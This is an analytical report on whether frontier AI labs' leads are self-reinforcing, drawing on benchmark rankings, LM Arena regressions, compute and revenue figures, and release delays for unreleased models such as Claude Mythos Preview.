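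The calculation favors followers by assuming that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If newer methods are similar, a lab with less compute gains less from the same idea. The tenfold ratio is also only an example, based on total compute spending by two of the smaller Chinese developers, and labs differ in the share of that spending they use for training.

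### When diminishing returns close a gap

Followers could catch up even without copying anyone, if each further improvement costs more than the last. Raman and colleagues work out when this would happen. In their model, a developer's capability in a skill depends only on what that developer has invested so far. Let g be the developer's gap to the best rival in a skill and Δθ its improvement over the next period. The catch-up condition is

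sum of (g × Δθ) ≥ β × sum of g²,

where the sums run over all developers and skills, and β is a fixed positive number. For one follower and one skill, this simplifies to Δθ ≥ β × g. In each period the follower must gain at least a fixed share of the gap.

Dividing by β shows that the gap can never exceed Δθ / β. If diminishing returns push every developer's improvements towards zero, the gap must shrink towards zero too.

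The catch-up condition is not enough to close the gap without diminishing returns. In the steady example at the start of this report, the follower is 30 points behind and gains 5 points a month. That is a sixth of the gap, so the condition holds with β = 1/6. But the leader also gains 5 points a month, so the gap stays at 30 and closes only if the leader slows down.

Leaders have not slowed down so far. In the model, no lab invests more than a fixed amount per period, because even winning every comparison has a limited value, but real labs have raised their training compute about fivefold a year. Total progress can continue even if each additional chip contributes less than the one before, and the top score on the ECI has risen faster since late 2024 than before. The proof therefore describes what would happen if progress levelled off, and does not explain why leads were short during years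 when progress sped up.

Raman and colleagues also explain why a follower's gains might be proportional to how far behind it is. Competition gives it a reason to invest in its weak skills, and that investment should bring faster improvement while easy gains remain. They acknowledge that this second assumption is restrictive because it excludes cases where a developer is far behind but further investment achieves little.

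### What the LM Arena votes show

To test for catch-up, Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations. They looked at eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model. They then fitted

improvement = developer's norm in the category + category's norm in that quarter + β × gap.

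The estimate of β was 0.48 (standard error 0.12), which gives the 4.8 extra points per 10 points of gap mentioned earlier.

Because of the two norms, the 0.48 comes from developers that were further behind than usual and then improved more than usual. A developer that is always 100 points behind in coding and always improves by 20 contributes nothing to the estimate, because its norm already accounts for both. The estimate therefore shows gaps returning towards their usual size, which need not be zero, and is compatible with a follower that stays a steady distance behind. Some differences between developers did persist. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, a developer's relative strength stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

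One earlier objection was that labs that wait longer between releases fall further behind and then show bigger jumps. Raman and colleagues removed this problem by comparing categories within the same release, since the wait is the same for all of them, and the coefficient rose to 0.95. But this comparison can show only that labs improve their weakest skills, which they can do without getting any closer to the leader overall.

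Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. If voters happen to underrate a model by 10 points, its gap looks 10 points too large, and so does the improvement in the next model. Raman and colleagues subtracted the expected size of this error, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes into random halves and rated every model twice. No model had changed between the two ratings, so any apparent catch-up came from noise. It produced a coefficient of about 0.10, a fifth of the original estimate. These votes covered only three of the eight categories and four months of 2025, but noise in the voting is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

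This check cannot detect a different kind of regression. If training goes badly and a model really is weak in mathematics, it will score poorly in both halves of the votes, and the lab's next model will probably return to its normal standard whatever its rivals do. This appears to happen often. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its rival's strength, a model 10 points weaker in a category had a successor only 3.6 points weaker. A stronger rival made no detectable difference to the successor, though it should have helped if developers improved mainly by copying whoever was ahead. The comparison leaves out any advance that lifted all developers in the same quarter, so it may miss ideas that spread to everyone at once.

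The leader's advantage fell by 53 percent over the tenth-ranked model, 61 percent over the twentieth and 66 percent over the fiftieth. Part of this narrowing could come from the growing number of ranked models, because the tenth-best model in a larger group tends to be closer to the best even if no developer has caught up. Developers that release several similar models add to the effect, but they account for only part of the narrowing, since the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold.

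Preference voting also becomes less able to separate models as they improve. People vote on answers to their own questions, and once both answers are good, they choose by taste. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point advantage means winning 64 percent of votes. If that advantage shrinks by 53 percent, the leader still wins 57 percent. For comparison, Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, so voters can evidently miss differences that harder tests reveal.

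This ceiling could account for a large part of the 53 percent, but how much is unknown. On the ECI, which includes much harder problems, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight models did not shrink between 2025 and 2026. For everyday use, though, the convergence looks real. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, usage spread out across developers. The effective number of developers, a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

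### Which forces depend on people or public access

Automated research and greater secrecy would weaken some of these forces and leave others alone.

| Force | Does it need human researchers? | Does it need public information or access? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moves and rumour | Yes | No |
| Proof that a method works | No | Yes, but an announcement is enough |
| Distillation | No | Yes, to the model's outputs |
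| Efficiency methods spreading from the leader | Mostly, unless the leader publishes them | Partly |
| Cheaper chips | No | No |
| Diminishing returns | No | No |

Staff moves help followers catch up because researchers know their former employers' methods. If AI systems designed and ran most experiments, fewer employees might understand the full recipe, and rivals would learn less by hiring a lab's staff. Rumours would also have fewer sources.

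Distillation is the easiest force for a leader to weaken, because the leader controls access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on some types of account and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. A lab could also reserve its strongest model for its own staff or selected customers, leaving rivals to distil only the weaker models on general sale. Secrecy would also prevent a "four minute mile" effect, since rivals would not know what the leader had achieved.

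Cheaper chips would still help followers, but they help the leader as well. Of these causes, only diminishing returns would slow a leader no matter what it kept secret, and a leader could offset them for a time by investing more.

By the same rough calculation, secrecy could lengthen the lag. With shared efficiency gains of 6-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 8 months behind. If the leader kept its methods secret and the follower's own research improved efficiency only 2-fold a year, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's current level. A year later, it would need almost 18 months to reach the level the leader had by then.

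## Are money and compute narrowing the field?

Only three companies have held first place on the ECI since GPT-4, and at the end of 2025 the same three probably used more compute than any other AI developer. This supports the milder version of reinforcement for the whole period, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take turns at the top because hardly anyone else can afford to compete. But the evidence does not clearly support some observers' claim that the group has now shrunk to two, and among the three, the lab with the most money or chips has often not had the best model.

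### From better models to more compute

In the revenue loop, sales of one model pay for the chips to build the next. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Reported figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that Anthropic was set to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter alone, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In November it raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest ever, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

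The labs have also promised to spend many times what they earn. The next table combines figures from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

| Company | Revenue per year at the latest rate | Spending commitments | Commitments in years of revenue |
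|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | $895 billion | 11 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | about $750 billion | 15 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $510 billion | $1,080 billion | 2 |

The commitments run for years, and Alphabet's cover the whole company. These contracts secure chips that rivals then can't buy, which helps a lab if its sales keep growing, but it still owes the money if they stall. OpenAI's revenue hardly grew between the end of September and the end of November, leaving the company about 20 percent below its own target, and it has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. But a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, so one bad quarter will not force it to stop competing.

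Revenue has followed general capability only loosely. The Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI's stall partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model in mid-November, so it cannot explain the stall in October. OpenAI also held or shared first place on the ECI for most of those two months. Anthropic's record fits the loop just as poorly. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI was leading. After Anthropic took first place in June, its quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and the dollar increase also shrank. Customers were mainly paying for coding and agentic work, in which Claude was already strong, and those skills make up only part of a general index.

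It is also hard to show that the extra chips produced the better model. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, the model that took first place in June. The compute Anthropic bought in the second quarter came too late to train Mythos Preview, though it could have mattered more for the autumn models.

Growing this fast is expensive, which slows the loop, because a lab whose sales exceed its plans has to buy extra compute at higher short-term prices. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the drop mainly to compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

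### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column shows how far behind OpenAI each lab would be if compute were the only difference, using the previous section's rough formula for the lag and assuming efficiency improves sixfold a year.

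| Lab | Compute, in millions of H100s | 90 percent range | Implied lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 41 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 60 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 112 days |

The first three are in the same order as on the ECI at that date. Anthropic's implied lag of 41 days is also within the one to three and a half months by which its best models had been missing first place. The match may be partly luck. The ranges overlap, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta as especially uncertain, because each lab shares its parent company's chips with other businesses. Labs also differ in how much compute they set aside for research. OpenAI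 used about half of its for research in 2025 and the rest to serve customers.

Even taken at face value, these differences amount to less than four months. They cannot explain why Meta was out of contention for much longer, or how Anthropic overtook two labs with more chips. In early 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first of the five labs for its models but last for both data and compute, and still predicted that it would lead at the end of the year (*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*). The prediction looks right so far, but the compute ranking was probably wrong. FutureSearch ranked xAI second, while Epoch AI later estimated that xAI had about half as much compute as Anthropic.

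The five frontier labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which put the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 percent. Compute outside the five labs goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, other companies' cloud services and similar uses. But OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing threefold. If two labs started with a combined 20 percent share and kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

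In that scenario, the ratio of their compute to everyone else's would rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. By the same rough formula, a rival whose compute grew no faster than everyone else's would fall about ten months further behind over those five years. That would keep most companies from ever reaching first place, but the change would be slow, and the scenario is extrapolated from only two years of growth.

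Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, probably because these two labs were renting so much. Smaller developers have to pay the higher prices without comparable revenue.

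### Can money buy a way back?

Meta and xAI have both tried to return to the frontier by spending heavily. Meta still had the best open-weight model in the summer of 2024, but its next generation, Llama 4, disappointed in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then rebuilt the company's AI work around a new lab. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the effort, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. Zuckerberg also offered leading researchers enormous pay.

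The new lab's models, including Muse Spark and the later Muse Wonder, have brought Meta closer to the leaders again. In the third week of November 2026, Muse Wonder ranked fourth in the user votes collected by Arena (formerly LM Arena), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It was 16 points behind the leader, so voters would prefer the leader's answer about 52 percent of the time. Meta was further behind on broader tests, with no Muse model in the top six on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late October. A Meta employee had told Axios in the summer that the company still felt behind in both models and development.

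xAI started from a better position, since Grok 4 had nearly taken first place in 2025, but Grok 4 and its successor then lost ground to newer models. In 2026 Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, and SpaceX agreed to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. That summer Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and slightly below Claude Fable 5. Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models".

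When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in late October, the leading model scored 58 and no xAI model scored above 50. According to International Business Times UK, Musk said in November that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

So money seems to buy a return to the chasing group within about a year, but not first place. It isn't clear that money was the main cause of the return. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1,659 and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,678, though its maker, Moonshot, is a Chinese start-up with no comparably large parent company. Meta and xAI had the same chance as Moonshot to learn from the leaders, and might have regained some ground with much less spending.

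### Google's fall and recovery

Google spent most of 2026 without a competitive model. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and for more than seven months afterwards its only new proprietary models were in the smaller Flash class. Several leading researchers left, including its chief scientist. At the end of September, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

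Google closed that gap with a single model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

This is a useful test because a self-reinforcing lead should be hardest to overcome once it is large. The leaders had moved more than 20 points ahead of Google, and the gap closed within weeks. The timing of releases explains part of that speed. Google must have been training Argon for months while its public score stood still, so its internal models had probably not fallen as far behind as its released ones.

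Money from other businesses gave Google time to recover. Seven months without a leading model would have been much more dangerous for a lab that depended on selling its own models. Alphabet had an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Some of that revenue came from renting chips to Anthropic, so Google earned money from a rival's success. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and the company expects it to total $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027.

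### Is it now a two-company race?

"Four years after ChatGPT, the frontier is a two-horse race", Parekh wrote in late November 2026. His evidence on capability was the ECI, on which the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174. Other rankings from the same weeks vary widely:

| Ranking | Date | Leader | Google's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sixth, 8 points behind |
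| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, by 1 point |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Third, about 1 point behind second place |
| Arena user votes | 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, second and third |

The best evidence for a two-company race between Anthropic and OpenAI held for one day. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its index, in which the two companies took the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, and its nearest rival, GPT-6 Astra, scored seven points more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google on top. Carbon was then available only to selected users, so counting only models on general sale would make the two companies' lead last a little longer.

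The choice of tests also made the two companies look further ahead of their rivals. Argon and GPT-6 Astra were level at 53 on the older version of the index, but version 5 put them at 50 and 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Version 5 is the first to give most of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. The earlier comparisons of open-weight models also found longer lags on private tests, so the wider gaps may be closer to the truth. But they appeared because Artificial Analysis changed how it measured the field, not because the field suddenly narrowed.

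A separate test supports the two-company view more directly. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was weak at software engineering. They judged Gemini 4 Neon a big improvement but "still overrated". The Arena votes point the other way, but they separate strong models poorly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was only seventh in the Arena, level with the much older Claude Opus 4.6.

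The field looks wider still in individual skills. When version 5 came out, Anthropic led four of its nine tests, OpenAI two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot one each. In late 2026, two companies appear to have usually led on broad tests, with Google close enough to pass them and at least three others able to match them in at least one skill. Amazon joined the chasing group in December with its Ergo model.

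### Customers have been more loyal than rankings

OpenAI's commercial lead lasted about three and a half years, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to about the spring of 2026. The longest unbroken lead in capability, as measured by the ECI, was GPT-4's, which lasted less than a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September after growing by half from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $33 billion in the second. The revenue comparison is approximate because annualised revenue has no standard definition and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its figure.

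Habit helps explain the difference, especially among ordinary users. ChatGPT kept growing even when Anthropic or Google had the top model, and OpenAI's products now have about a billion users. Distribution can also keep a product growing without a top model. Google's Gemini app reached a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Google had no model near the top for most of that year.

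Business customers are less attached to any one lab. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, written in spring 2026, describes companies that avoid long contracts with a single lab so they can switch as the ranking changes. By then Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses, after its coding tool became popular. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, had also expanded its sale of OpenAI's models.

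Many customers don't need the best model. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and cost about an eighth as much per task. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. By August, the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume OpenAI had handled for developers at the end of March. That comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size, because its figure is from a later date and its tokens are probably much cheaper. Still, when customers will buy a slightly weaker model, a lead in capability brings in less money to fund the next lead.

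### Outside capital can help either side

Investors can strengthen a leader by funding more spending than its sales could cover, and they can rescue a company that is behind. In 2026 they did both. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, in the middle of Google's long spell without a leading model. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, ten days after releasing the model that led the ECI. OpenAI had one of the two best models in the autumn but struggled to raise $20 billion.

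One deal helped both a leader and a challenger. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built to train Grok. The site had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic got the capacity much sooner than it could have built it. In return, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to a company that was still trying to overtake it and was expanding a second site, Colossus 2, to 1.4 million H100s.

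Money makes a lead self-reinforcing only if labs that are further ahead get more of it. Alphabet's advertising profits and the profits of Meta and SpaceX don't depend on how their models rank. These profits speed up a company's AI development by the same amount whether it is ahead or behind, so they help it catch up when it is behind. This protects companies that already have a large business but does little for newcomers. It favours a small field in which the leader changes, much as the rankings show.

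That balance depends on investors' patience. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 percent after it reported third-quarter results that showed slower growth in search and $9.1 billion more cash going out than coming in. If outside money became scarce, labs would have to pay for more of their chips from sales. That would strengthen the revenue loop and leave OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more exposed than Google or Anthropic.

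## Do public rankings hide longer leads?

Public rankings can hide a lead only to the extent that the leading lab holds its models back longer than its rivals do. Based on the known delays, a hidden lead could be up to about three and a half months. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a similarly capable model roughly two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and eight weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it.

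If better models speed up research, a self-reinforcing lead would appear inside the lab first, before anyone outside could rank the models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used the same skill. Anthropic limited access to 11 launch partners, including its rival Google, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

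Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first wide internal use to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The public got a model of similar strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Trusted partners got Mythos 5 that day, the same model without those safeguards. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this class up to 105 days before ordinary customers did. The head start may have been shorter because, as scaling01 points out, the February version was not necessarily as good as the one Anthropic described in April.

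Estimates of how far ahead Mythos was differ widely. *Over eight months of progress in two* starts from an estimate that Anthropic's models were now improving 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before. It projects that Mythos could succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody could check this projection directly, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research nonprofit METR tracks this measure, warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also had no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the obvious rival.

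*How good is Mythos?* compares the model with those of all labs and finds a much smaller lead. Mythos was five to seven months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models, but only one to two months ahead of the trend for the whole field, because Anthropic had been behind. Mythos scored an estimated 161 on the ECI, about 6 points more than Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was already 3.6 points above Opus 4.6, so more than half of the gain only brought Anthropic level with OpenAI.

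GPT-5.5 came out in late April. On the ECI, its Pro version scored about the same as the estimate for Mythos. The two were also close in cybersecurity, the field in which Mythos had attracted the most attention:

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 83.1% | 81.8% | not reported |
| "The Last Ones" (simulated attack on a company network) | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report | 6 of 10 |
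| "Cooling Tower" (a harder simulated attack) | none | none | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 also cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token, so it might have come out ahead on an equal budget.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated attacks, and no rival in the comparison matched it. The difference on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If Mythos and a rival were equally good and had nine successes in 20 combined attempts, Mythos would lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real difference more likely. A ranking by release date would miss this improvement because Anthropic did not change the model's name.

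OpenAI's unbroken 180-day lead on the ECI, from December 2025 to June 2026, includes about two weeks in April when Anthropic had announced a better model. Counting Anthropic's model from its first internal use extends Anthropic's lead to about eight weeks, but a fair comparison would also count GPT-5.5 from its first use inside OpenAI, and OpenAI has not published that date. If OpenAI also spent six weeks testing its model internally, Anthropic's lead was again about two weeks.

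Models that outsiders cannot use sometimes have publicly visible effects. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. GPT-5.5 was also on sale by then, so Mythos may not account for the whole increase.

### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. That month Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the ECI, which did not include the new model. Mathematicians could check the manuscripts, but they could not give the model other problems or compare it with any unreleased models at Anthropic or Google. The manuscripts prove that OpenAI had a remarkable model, but they don't show how far ahead of its rivals OpenAI was.

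OpenAI gave a further clue in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company stood. The loss is the average of

−ln p,

where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics".

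In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guessed from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the mathematics model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, the public got a closely related model about six weeks after the manuscripts appeared.

A model can be much weaker than a close relative. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At 14 ECI points a year, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

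OpenAI also had a newer, unreleased internal model by late November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots it separately from the released models, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. Loss alone doesn't show how many months of capability the gap represents.

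### How long labs hold models back

Nobody has measured the usual delay between internal and public models. The known cases start the clock at different points:

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release | about 7 months |
| o1 | Project known to exist, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview | 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement of its results | Release | 117 days |
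| Mythos Preview | First wide internal use | Release of Claude Fable 5 | 105 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Publication of the manuscripts | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, if gw is right | about 6 weeks |

The first two figures, from Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, probably overstate the delay. A model that has just finished pretraining still needs months of further training and testing. The delay for o1 is measured from the earliest sign of the project, when OpenAI may not yet have had a model as good as the one it released.

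Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened the delays. They guess that an employee's inside knowledge is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the lab employees they asked tended to agree. But this guess is about how useful the information is to one well-connected safety researcher. It covers training methods and company attitudes as well as model capabilities, so it is a poor estimate of how far ahead internal models are.

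A METR chart of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased and unnamed, gives a shorter estimate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) read the chart and found two unreleased versions 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. dprkay thought the unreleased and public versions shared the same underlying models, in which case the comparison can't be used to judge the next generation.

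Release delays may have grown again in the summer of 2026, for reasons other than competition. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back or were still doing so. OpenAI had paused development of some models over safety concerns, and the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release. In July, scaling01 presumed that GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 were already trained. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about seven weeks later.

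### A steady lead behind a changing ranking

If every lab held its models back for the same time, the public ranking would be out of date but in the right order. A lead disappears from view only when the delays differ. Measured in days of progress,

public lead = internal lead − (leader's delay − rival's delay).

Suppose that labs A and B both improve by one ECI point every 25 days, and that A is always 4 points, or 100 days, ahead. B releases each model as soon as it is ready, while A waits 100 days. They take turns releasing a model every 50 days:

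| Day | Lab that releases | Score of the released model | A's best internal model | B's best internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 150 | 154 | 150 |
| 50 | B | 152 | 156 | 152 |
| 100 | A | 154 | 158 | 154 |
| 150 | B | 156 | 160 | 156 |

The top place changes hands every 50 days, exactly as it would between two equal labs, although A's lead never shrinks.

The formula also limits how much a ranking can hide. Using the 105 days from the Mythos case, the hidden lead could be that long, or about 4 points at the usual pace, if the rival released immediately. But no frontier lab does, and if the rival needed six weeks for testing, the hidden lead would fall to about two months.

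A growing lead is harder to hide than a steady one, because the leader would have to keep lengthening the delay before it releases its models. Eventually outsiders would notice either a wider public gap or a longer wait between the first signs of a model and its release. Buck and Anders expect longer waits if one lab pulls ahead because its AI speeds up its research. A lab sure of its lead has less need to release its best model to compete.

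OpenAI's two longest known release delays, for GPT-4 and o1, came before two of its largest public leads, so those leads may have been longer than the rankings show. But a lab that withholds its best model gives up sales that could help pay for chips. A long voluntary delay is also more expensive now than in 2022, because several labs are close in capability and have large bills to pay.

### Results at nearly the same time

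A lab with a long hidden lead should produce results that rivals cannot match for months. But in some prominent cases, labs have reported similar results from unreleased models at nearly the same time.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within two days of each other that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Both models scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had "separately" found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

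These cases make a lead of a year or more less plausible, since a lab that far ahead should have been the only one with such results for longer. They are much weaker evidence about a lead of a few months, because in both cases something other than the models' abilities set the date.

The olympiad takes place once a year, so if one lab's model had become good enough in September 2024 and the other's in June 2025, both would still have announced their gold medals in July. An equal score doesn't imply equal ability either, because a six-problem exam separates strong models poorly. The forum writer tdko thought Google had been ahead because its answers were more polished (*tdko's Shortform*).

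Anthropic and OpenAI chose a common date for announcing their cryptographic findings after consulting the US government. They made the discoveries "in recent months", but are withholding the exact timelines and have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. One company could have been about three months ahead of the other. Even the true dates would partly reflect when each company started looking. If one lab's models had been capable of the discovery since March and the other's since September, but both labs began testing in October, both would make the discovery in October.

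Coincidences are also easier to remember than results that only one lab has announced, such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The labs are not fully independent either, because a rumour of a rival's success could let a somewhat weaker model reach the same result, though not a model that was far behind.

GPT-5.5 matching Mythos is better evidence of near parity. AISI tested both models itself on the same simulated attack, and the release dates are public. The comparison also includes a model that Anthropic had considered too capable to release. But it is one case, mostly in one field, and Anthropic's next version did better still.

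### What the labs could disclose

Pachocki proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that labs rarely share such data. The OpenAI and Anthropic curves help outsiders follow each company's progress, but they cannot show who is ahead, because loss depends on the test text and OpenAI measured it on its own code. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning.

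Loss per token also depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. If the first has a loss of 0.76 per token, the second has 0.84, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is more than half the distance back to GPT-4, even though neither model predicts the document better.

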